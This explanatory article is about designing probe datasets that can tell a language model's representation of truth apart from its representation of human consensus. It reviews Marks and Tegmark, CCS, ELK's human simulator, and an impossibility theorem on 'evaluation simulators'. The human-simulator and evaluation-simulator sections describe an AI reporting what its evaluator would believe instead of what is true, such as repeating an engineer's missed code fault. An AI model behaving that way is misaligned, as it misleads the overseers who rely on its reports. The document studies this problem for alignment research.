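# Building probe datasets that separate truth from human consensus in language models

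## Why ordinary true/false statements cannot tell truth from consensus

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts true statements from false ones by reading a language model's internal state instead of its answers. Researchers build these probes hoping to find out what a model has learned about the world, even when its output is wrong or misleading. The probes work well on simple statements of fact, but this success is hard to interpret because people also believe nearly all of the true statements, and language models learn from text that people wrote. A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Egypt" may have found a feature that represents truth or one that represents what people believe. To tell which, a researcher needs statements on which truth and human opinion differ, and these are hard to collect.

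### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand, called activations. The model's next word depends on these activations, so anything the model computes about a sentence and uses later has to be in them in some form.

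A probe takes the activations as input and gives back a guess about some property of the text. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. We can picture θ as a direction in the space of possible activations, with the probe measuring how far a statement lies along it. Training the probe means choosing θ and b so that its outputs match a set of labels, while the language model stays unchanged. Researchers keep the probe simple because, if a weighted sum is enough to recover a property, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to identify it.

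In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) followed the field's typical method more carefully than most. They filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 people, writing one true and one false statement for each. They drew the false countries as often as those countries appeared in the true statements, since otherwise a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. Then they ran the statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activations over the final full stop, where an earlier experiment had suggested that the models store information about the whole sentence. They calculated θ either by logistic regression or by subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. The probes also worked on new subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on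 comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

Accuracy of this kind depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", and a cut-off that works for cities may work badly for another subject. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Below 0.5, false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

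### One set of labels, two readings

Each statement has a truth label T, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. It also has a consensus label C, which is 1 if a chosen group of people believes it is true and 0 if they believe it is false. Both labels are 1 for "Paris is in France" and 0 for "Paris is in Egypt", and they match for the other statements in the list too.

Training a probe uses only the activations and one column of zeros and ones. If the truth labels (T) and the consensus labels (C) are identical, training a probe for truth is the same calculation as training one for consensus. Both give the same θ and the same AUROC, and adding ten thousand more statements of the same sort would not change that. Including a few statements on which the labels differ hardly helps. If ten statements in a thousand are popular errors, a probe that tracked popular belief perfectly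 would still score 99% against the truth labels, and most people would call it an excellent truth probe.

Negating statements does not separate truth from consensus either, because people who think Paris is in France also reject the claim that it is not. Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from the likelihood of the text (the probability that a language model gives to it). After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model ranks "France" above every other country, although the resulting sentence is false. Truth and log-likelihood correlate at −0.63 on negated city statements, against +0.85 on the plain ones. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and say that they therefore cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", or from what educated people believe.

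One of Marks and Tegmark's test sets consists of machine-written claims that human labellers had marked as true or false, keeping only the claims on which no labeller dissented. The T column in that set is therefore the same as the C column for that group of labellers. A consensus label should always name the group it describes, because groups can disagree. Marks and Tegmark's list of cities marks "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, but officials of the Russian government, which annexed the city in 2014, would mark it false.

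Intervening on a model does not separate truth from consensus either when T and C agree on the test statements. Marks and Tegmark added their probe direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". With the best probe for the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers 85% of the way from the model's normal response to false statements to its normal response to true ones. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it answers. But a model that answered using a feature for "people hold this true" would have reacted in the same way, since T and C agree on the Spanish statements too.

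*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason to expect such features to form. It describes a one-layer model trained on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it developed a linear separation between true and false, which lowered its prediction error because the accuracy of a text so far helps predict the rest. The paper reports a matching pattern in ordinary pretrained models. The toy data was built to group statements by truth, but real text presumably groups them by writer, and writers state what they believe, including their errors. The same pressure to reduce prediction error could therefore produce a feature for some community's beliefs about as easily as one for truth.

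### The direct translator and the human simulator

The worry goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans end with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to show it still in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the rigging. The developers therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for a person to judge with confidence, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes no person can follow.

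Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point of the room, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and reports that. In the training scenes the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when the answer matters. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and fits the labels better than the direct translator, so training favours it.

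Christiano and colleagues were reasoning about the worst case, so they treated one plausible counterexample as enough to reject a training method. They did not try to estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. A linear probe also differs from their reporter because it is only a weighted sum, which cannot compute what a person would conclude. It can behave like a human simulator only if the model has already computed what people would conclude and represents the result along a direction. That would be a strange coincidence in a system that predicts camera images, but it is close to what one would expect in a system trained entirely to predict what people write.

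### Burns's guess and his three worries

The first well-known attempt to find truth in a language model without human labels came a year later. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called their method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It turns each yes–no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the bare words "Yes" and "No" no longer set the groups apart, and then looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two statements make this quantity small on average:

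(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Across ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe with access to the labels.

Using no labels avoids the labellers' mistakes, but consensus also passes both of these tests, because people who accept a statement mostly reject its opposite. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 follow-up, objects more broadly that CCS assumes the most prominent difference left after the subtraction is knowledge, when it could be something else.

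Burns said the paper does not show any ability to distinguish what a model "believes" from what a human would say. He guessed that the language models of the time had a truth-like feature, one that behaves like truth on ordinary statements, but that it corresponded very roughly to "what a human would say is true". He thought they had no separate feature for what the model took to be actually true, though a future model that knew more than people do might have one. If he was right, no probe could have found such a feature in a 2022 model, and a probe that succeeded on ordinary statements was detecting consensus.

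He had three worries about applying the method to such stronger models. One was that CCS was unreliable. It sometimes performed at chance, and it did worse on GPT-type models. He expected ordinary engineering to fix that, and he took the other two worries more seriously.

A strong model might have superhuman knowledge without ever computing whether a given English sentence is true. Burns compared this to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has superhuman concepts of Go that are not connected to language. He argued that a strong model shown a series of very hard questions with correct answers should continue with correct answers, if it has the knowledge. Tracking whether the text so far is true would help it do this, much as tracking the mood of a review helps in predicting the next sentence. He put the chance that future models would represent truth in this way, or that developers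 could easily make them do so, at 75 to 80 percent. The argument has a gap, because a model may be able to produce a true answer when the prompt calls for one without storing "this is true" in a form simple enough for a probe to read.

The remaining worry is the human simulator. A model that still predicts human text will still represent what a human would say, and CCS may find that feature instead of truth. Burns hoped that there would be few truth-like features. It may be useful for a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people think it is, but hardly whether Bill Gates in particular thinks so. With two candidates left, one more bit of information would identify the right one, and he suggested getting it from questions that no human can answer.

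Fabien Roger's follow-up experiments suggested that the search would be harder. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found twenty with similar accuracy. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these probes often worked as well, so picking out the right one could take at least twenty bits of information, where Burns had imagined one to three. Even random, untrained probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, helped by a scoring rule that allowed all the answers to be flipped if that improved the result. Burns replied that the twenty directions might sort the statements in the same way, in which case he would count them as one. The datasets could not have shown whether some directions followed truth and others opinion. Of the ten datasets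 in the CCS paper, two consisted of film and product reviews, where the "true" answer is whether the reviewer liked the thing, and others involved identifying the topic of a text or choosing the right ending to a story.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers met the abstract version of this difficulty decades earlier, while trying to explain how a physical state can be about something. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it lawfully correlates with. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, objected that on such a theory nothing can ever be mistaken. This is called the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with dogs and foxes. Suppose that dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and that a fox in poor light sometimes causes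 it too. The state correlates better with the disjunction "dog or fox" than with "dog" alone. If correlation fixes meaning, the state therefore means "dog or fox", and the fox produced no error, even though we would like to say that the state means "dog" and the fox was mistaken for one.

Dretske's defence was that a mental state's meaning is settled during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger it. Fodor replied that a fox would also have triggered the state if one had appeared during the lessons. Because the lessons contained no foxes, they did not rule out that the state meant "dog or fox". The same objection applies to training probes. A training set of city statements contains no popular errors, so it does not rule out that the probe detects "people believe this" instead of truth.

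One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil over a fox, just as a researcher would have labelled a popular error "false". Fodor rejected this reply because it makes the meaning of the state depend on the teacher's intentions, which a theory based on correlation cannot legitimately use. For a probe, the objection is more practical, because the researcher's intentions have no effect on θ unless some statement in the dataset reflects them.

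The problem has no agreed solution in philosophy, and the forum dialogue *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* argues that people who interpret neural networks face the same problem. An experimenter can still make progress on a narrower question, as another of Fodor's examples suggests. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature, and he saw no grounds for saying that it represents one rather than the other. But an experimenter can hold one temperature fixed, change the other, and measure the coin. For a probe, this means finding statements whose truth changes while people's opinion of them stays the same.

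## What a dataset must contain to separate the two

Ordinary datasets contain true statements that people believe and false ones that they reject. To separate truth from consensus, a dataset must also contain true statements that people reject and false ones that they believe. The table gives one example of each kind, based on what European scientists believed in about 1840.

| | The group believes it (C = 1) | The group rejects it (C = 0) |
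|---|---|---|
| True (T = 1) | The Earth orbits the Sun. | Microbes cause cholera. |
| False (T = 0) | An invisible aether carries light waves. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |

The two statements about the Earth and the Sun are agreeing statements, because T and C match. The statements about cholera and the aether are disagreeing ones. If all four cells are the same size, a statement's consensus label doesn't help predict its truth label, so a probe that tracks only consensus scores 50% against T.

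On the disagreeing statements alone, T and C are exact opposites, so a probe with 20% accuracy against T has 80% accuracy against C, and an AUROC of 0.2 against T becomes 0.8 against C. A score far below chance against T is good evidence that the probe follows the group's opinion. A score near chance is harder to interpret, because it could come from a probe that tracks neither property or from one that gives them equal weight.

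True statements that people reject are the hardest to collect. One shortcut is to negate a popular error. "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" is false and widely believed, so "Goldfish do not forget everything within seconds" is true and widely disbelieved. But if a researcher produces all the true, unpopular statements this way, they will all contain "not", and a probe that detects "not" will seem to detect truth. The dataset also needs popular errors that are themselves negative, such as "Goldfish cannot remember anything for a month", because reversing them gives true statements without "not". It should also balance subject matter and likelihood across the categories, since likelihood often rises with both truth and popularity.

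Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, covered all four combinations of true or false with believed or rejected. They chose 15 historical personas, including Darwin, Thucydides and a generic Victorian spiritualist, and had a language model write 120 statements per combination for each persona. A statement counts as believed if the persona or their contemporaries would have believed it. The false statements believed at the time cover the same topics as the false statements rejected at the time. They could not match topics this way for the true statements rejected at the time, so comparisons involving those statements are weaker.

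### Whose consensus

"What people believe" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own measurement. For example, much of the public accepts the claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains, but neuroscientists reject it, and much of the text that mentions it debunks it. C could be 1 or 0 depending on which meaning the researcher intends.

Measuring what most people believe requires surveying a named population with the same wording that the model will see. Turning the resulting percentage into a binary label loses information, because 52% and 97% both become C = 1. It is safer to keep the percentage, or to leave out statements on which the group is nearly split. Expert belief needs a separate survey and a decision about who counts as an expert.

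What most text says about a claim depends on how often a body of writing asserts or denies it. These counts can differ from the results of any survey, because some people write far more than others and websites copy each other. They also differ from a sentence's likelihood, which depends on its exact wording as well as its claim.

A fourth version is what the model predicts people would say. A researcher can measure it by asking the model, for example, what share of Americans would call the statement true. This version matters most for the human simulator, because a probe can only find public opinion as the model represents it. Suppose the model is wrong about the majority view on 20 of 100 statements where T and the survey labels disagree. A probe that perfectly tracks the model's predictions will then score 80% against the survey labels and 20% against T. A researcher who hasn't collected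 those predictions might mistake the 20% for evidence that the probe partly tracks truth.

The last version of consensus is what people would believe after ideal inquiry, with all the evidence and unlimited time. Some philosophers define truth this way. No dataset can separate this version from truth, because any evidence for the T label is also evidence about what people would believe after such inquiry.

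A model may represent the beliefs of several groups at once. The forum post *two challenges for elk* describes an AI that guards a diamond and tracks what the thief, a security guard and various onlookers believe. If one of these agents usually agrees with the AI in training, a reporter may learn to read that agent's beliefs instead of the AI's own. A probe dataset can address this by giving each group its own column. Separate columns for the public and for experts, combined with the truth labels, produce eight cells, some of which will be hard to fill. If the researcher took the truth labels from a textbook, the cells where experts are wrong will be empty.

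### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 statements, and the truth label T and the consensus label C agree on 950 of them. A probe that tracks only consensus scores 95% against the truth labels. A probe that tracks truth can easily make enough ordinary mistakes to score 95% too, so overall accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

Now suppose the researcher collects 100 statements for each cell and averages the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

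| | Believed | Disbelieved | Effect of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| False | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Effect of truth | 0.54 | 0.56 | |

Among believed statements, true ones score on average 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54 higher than false ones. Among disbelieved statements, the difference is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56. The effect of truth is the average of these two differences, 0.55. Believed statements score 0.33 higher than disbelieved ones when both are true and 0.35 higher when both are false, so the average effect of consensus is 0.34.

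The interaction measures how much the effect of truth depends on what people believe. Here it is 0.54 − 0.56 = −0.02, which is close to zero, so the effects of truth and consensus add. A probe that gave 0.9 to true statements that people believe and 0.1 to everything else would have effects of 0.4 for truth and 0.4 for consensus, and an interaction of 0.8. It would be detecting whether a statement is both true and believed, which is a different property from either truth or consensus.

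With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe in the table classifies all four averages correctly, counting 0.95 and 0.62 as true and 0.41 and 0.06 as false. This isn't enough to call it a truth probe, because public opinion moves its score by more than 60% as much as truth does, and individual statements scatter around their averages. If the scores in the two cells where truth and opinion disagree follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probe misclassifies about 27% of the true statements that people reject and 33% of the false ones that they believe. A false claim could score above the cut-off if people believe it strongly enough.

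The 60% figure depends on the scale. Converting the four averages to log-odds, which undoes the probe's sigmoid, gives a consensus effect about 74% as large as the truth effect. The probe responds to both truth and consensus on either scale.

### How many statements

Statements on which truth and consensus disagree are scarce, so chance can substantially affect a probe's measured accuracy on them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard calculation for language model tests. If a probe classifies a share p of n independent statements correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way for the 50 disagreeing statements in the dataset of 1,000, 10 points for 100 statements, and 5 for 400. Halving the margin requires four times as many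 statements.

Averages of scores are somewhat more precise. With 100 statements per cell and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, the effects of truth and consensus have margins of error of about 0.04, so the 0.34 is well above zero. The interaction's margin is twice as large, about 0.08, and the −0.02 is well within it.

These figures assume that the items are independent, but a probe that gets one statement about vaccines wrong will probably get others wrong for the same reason. If the probe got either all or none of the statements on each topic right, 100 statements on ten topics would provide only as much evidence as ten independent statements, and the margin of error would grow from 10 points to 31. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for the correlation between results within each topic. Miller computed them for three existing tests. On DROP, which asks many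 questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. It was 1.88 times as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements these methods for language model evaluations. For their main comparisons, Sturgeon and colleagues use a simpler method and treat each of the 15 personas as one observation.

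### What does an ordinary probe track?

Researchers who want to separate truth from consensus may be asking which property a probe picks up under standard training, or whether the model represents both properties. A dataset with four cells can help answer either question, but each requires a different experiment.

To find out what an ordinary probe tracks, the researcher trains it only on statements where truth and consensus agree, then tests it on statements where they disagree. The training labels must fit both truth and consensus. Including popular errors labelled "false" would teach the probe to ignore consensus, and its success on the test would no longer show what ordinary training produces.

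There is some reason to expect a probe trained only on statements where truth and consensus agree to learn a mixture of the two. Suppose the model represents truth and consensus along perpendicular directions. Making a statement true moves the activations by a distance a along the truth direction, and making it believed moves them by b along the consensus direction. In the training statements, both changes always happen together. Subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones, as Marks and Tegmark did, therefore gives a probe direction θ with a component a for truth and b for consensus. When θ is used to score a new statement, truth changes the score by a² and consensus changes it by b², so a consensus feature twice as strong as the truth feature has four times the influence. In this idealised case, logistic regression with the usual penalty on large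 weights produces the same mixture, because using both features lets it separate the statements equally well with smaller weights.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly says that its probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, reasoning that models learn mainly by imitating human text.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured how a probe's scores vary with one kind of consensus, the beliefs of a past era. They trained the probe on Marks and Tegmark's ordinary statements, using the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, and applied it to the historical ones. The average raw scores, which can be negative, were +0.41 for true statements that the era believed, −1.10 for false ones it believed and −0.97 for false ones it rejected. Among statements the era believed, true ones therefore scored 1.51 higher than false ones. False statements scored 0.13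 lower when the era believed them than when it rejected them. True statements scored 0.24 higher when the era believed them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This probe does not follow the opinions of Darwin's contemporaries. People today reject the aether and accept germ theory, in agreement with the truth labels, so the probe may still follow their opinions. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on modern facts to match Victorian opinion unless something leads the model to treat that opinion as current.

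### Does the model represent both?

The other question requires two probes, both trained on balanced cells, one with the T labels and one with the C labels. Because T and C are uncorrelated in this dataset, neither probe can succeed by learning the other's property. The researcher then tests each probe against both sets of labels, on topics absent from the training set. If the model represents truth and consensus separately, each probe should do well on its own labels and score about 50% on the other's.

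Comparing the two directions, usually by cosine similarity, adds some information. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researcher has to train both probes under the same conditions, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and on whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. A T probe from one layer and a C probe from another could differ for reasons unrelated to truth or consensus.

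Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false statements that people of an era believed from false statements that they rejected. The probe reached 95.2% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's, about what two random directions would give. These results don't establish that the model has a separate direction for historical belief, because the two sets of statements may also have differed in kind. The instructions for writing them asked for superseded theories and real misconceptions of the time in the believed set, but allowed invented historical events in the rejected set. A probe could do well by telling theories from made-up events, without any representation of what people at the time believed. Training on true statements as well, with the same kinds of claim for every combination of truth and belief, would help rule this out.

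The most complete example of the method comes from logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses 1,280 short arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the premises are absurd. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats. A conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world. Combining validity and plausibility again gives four cells. Because plausibility here means truth and not common belief, the experiment doesn't test the separation of truth from consensus, but its design is a model for doing so.

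When the model Qwen2.5-32B was asked to judge whether arguments were valid without working through the steps, it was right on 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 98% of invalid arguments with implausible ones. When validity and plausibility conflicted, accuracy fell to 61% for valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 67.5% for invalid arguments with plausible ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias as the average of the two drops in accuracy, (39.1 + 30.5)/2 = 34.8 percentage points, or about 0.35 on a scale where 1 means the model judges by plausibility alone.

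They then found a direction for each property by subtracting average activations. Across two models and two ways of prompting, the validity and plausibility directions had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two unrelated yes–no tasks, at 0.10 to 0.13 and −0.12 to −0.17. This comparison is a useful control because any two yes–no tasks might share a direction for "yes". Adding the plausibility direction to the activations changed the model's judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed its judgements of plausibility.

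Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to study what the model took to be valid, so they sorted the arguments by the model's answers instead of the correct ones. Doing the same in a study of consensus would be risky. The model often called arguments valid because their conclusions were plausible. With cells of equal size, its error rates imply that about two-thirds of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with one-third of those it called invalid. Sorting by the model's answers therefore mixes some plausibility into the validity direction. A study of truth and consensus can avoid this by using the correct labels in balanced cells.

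The last step is to intervene on each direction and ask the model both "Is this true?" and "Do most people believe this?" If truth and consensus are separate, pushing along the T direction should change only the first answer, and pushing along the C direction should change only the second. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, since a probe can read information that the model never uses. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists use as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. A consensus feature could meet all four on statements where truth and consensus agree, so the dataset needs statements where they disagree for these requirements to distinguish the two.

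### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one broad class of training methods, no number of correct labels can guarantee that a system will report the truth.

Causal influence diagrams can represent training, using arrows between variables to show what affects what. Some variables are facts about the world, some are decisions by the AI system, and one is the utility, or the reward that training maximises. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system has the variable's value when it decides. A variable is observable to someone with direct access to it and latent to anyone else. Neptune's position was latent to the astronomers who calculated it from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and became observable to Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846.

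The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each one, and the reporter may be able to infer from them whether the sun was shining. The developers have no sunshine readings, so they can reward a correct answer about temperature but cannot check one about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

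Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer matches the world, while an honest one is whatever the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest but false call. Friedl and colleagues show that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, but the difference matters when testing probes on current models. If a model has learned a popular error, a probe that accurately reads what the model represents as true will match the popular answer instead of the T label. Before counting such a case as consensus tracking, a researcher needs some independent evidence that the model represents the correct answer as true.

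The theorem adds an evaluator, who judges each answer and gives the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, without error. The system might learn to output whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

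The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true, and giving the answer that the evaluator would give. The evaluator is right throughout training, so both goals call for the same answers there, and a system that always gives the evaluator's answer gets a perfect score. By assumption, the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside training, such as when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, and the system then repeats the evaluator's mistake. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

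A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can predict a mistake from the information it has, repeating the mistake earns more reward than telling the truth, and every fully capable system becomes an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do not necessarily have this effect, because the system cannot predict them. The theorem also requires some technical conditions, including that the system's answers affect the world only through the reward.

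Several of the assumptions make the developers' task easier: developers and system describe the world with the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator reports an honest best guess based on a correct model of the world. The theorem depends most on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and if they favoured honest ones, the theorem would not apply. The theorem also establishes only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely that is.

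### What the theorem implies for probes

The theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour. It does not strictly apply to probes, which read activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. But the core of the proof needs only two solutions that fit the training data equally well. In probe training, the labeller corresponds to the evaluator, and the statements on which truth and consensus agree correspond to the training situations. A truth direction and a consensus direction can fit those statements equally well. Reading the internals does not remove this ambiguity, because the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined had access to them too.

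Probes do differ from the theorem's systems because their training favours whichever feature is stronger in the activations, as the calculation with a and b showed. That could help if the model represents truth more strongly than opinion, but in a model trained on human writing the reverse seems at least as likely.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* review 197 proposals for making a reporter translate directly, which means reporting what the predictor knows rather than what a person would believe. Many of the proposals rely on access to the predictor's internals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes inside the predictor, since a human simulator ignores anything that people cannot see. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person would find possible. A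 linear probe is probably too simple to do this. Another idea was to penalise reporters that depend on many activations, but working out what a person will believe may take fewer activations than working out what is true. That objection also applies to linear probes.

Identifying a human simulator requires a definition of predicting people that differs from reporting well. The review also suggests using cases where people are uncertain, or predicting their estimates of their own uncertainty. A C probe trained on survey percentages could do something similar. If 60% of people believe one true statement and 95% believe another, and the model is equally sure of both, a consensus feature, but not a truth feature, should give them different scores.

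The surest way around the proof is to change its premise by adding correctly labeled statements on which truth and consensus disagree. The two directions then no longer fit the data equally well. But whoever supplies the labels belongs to a group with its own beliefs. A researcher who uses a textbook to label popular errors separates truth from public opinion but not from expert opinion. To separate truth from expert opinion too, the dataset needs statements on which experts were wrong or had no opinion when people wrote the model's training text, and whose truth the researcher can establish in some other way.

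## Likelihood, role-play and obedience as rival explanations

A dataset that separates truth from consensus can still mislead if a third property varies with either one. Popular errors appear in a great deal of text, so a model may assign them high probability. If a probe scores them as true, a researcher could attribute the score to popular opinion when the probe was detecting likelihood. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments that separate truth from likelihood, from the opinions of characters in the prompt, and from obedience to instructions. None of these experiments varies what people in general believe, but they revealed confounds that any consensus dataset must also exclude.

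### Likely text and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of nonfactual text to test how a probe for likelihood would behave. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. A probe trained to distinguish these endings can learn likelihood but not truth. It classified statements about Spanish vocabulary accurately because their truth and log-likelihood correlate at 0.95. The correlation is −0.89 for the negated versions, and the probe did worse than chance on datasets with negative correlations like this. Probes trained on city statements and their negations did much better on the negated Spanish statements. The models therefore represent some information about truth that likelihood does not explain.

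The intervention results were less clear. Adding the likelihood direction to the activations of false Spanish statements moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers 70% of the way towards its response to true ones, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated on these statements, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer. Whatever the explanation, an intervention on such statements is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

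They also found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false city statements separate in one direction and their negations separate in the opposite one. In later layers, the two directions line up. A feature such as "these two things are closely associated" would produce the early pattern, since Beijing and China are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that probes can fail on negated statements. They rebuilt an earlier set of probes, which were small nonlinear neural networks, on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. After training on other subjects, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of statements about science but only 37 to 41% of negations of such statements, so they often labelled a negation the same way as the original. Adding the original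 science statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the science negations to between 53 and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe might track instead of truth. Some concern form, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and in the style of Wikipedia". Others concern opinion, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can rule out some of these by adding statements to the dataset, but only statements they can label with confidence, and those tend to be ones nobody disputes. Even so, the dataset Levinstein and Herrmann used labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is a popular simplification. Labels like this favour a probe that tracks common belief over one that tracks truth.

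*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failures under negation to the models rather than the probes. Probes trained on affirmative statements about six subjects failed on the negations of all six in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Success meant any AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. But four different kinds of probe gave nearly the same results in the more capable models, so the model seems to matter more than the probe. This makes negation less of a worry, but it doesn't address "commonly believed" or most of the other properties on the list.

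### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

CCS, which uses no labels, asks only that a probe's outputs for the two answers to a question, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to one and stay far from 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes–no property of the questions can satisfy this perfectly. Let h be 1 for some of the questions and 0 for the rest, chosen in any way at all. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then has a loss of

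(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The theorem proves that such a probe exists, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it. Holding the probe to stricter rules of probability would not solve the problem. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, points out that the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to one.

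To test what CCS probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS usually identified which reviews were positive when these words were absent, but its accuracy fell to 50% when they were added. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word.

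They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included her randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, although Alice had not yet given an opinion on them. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

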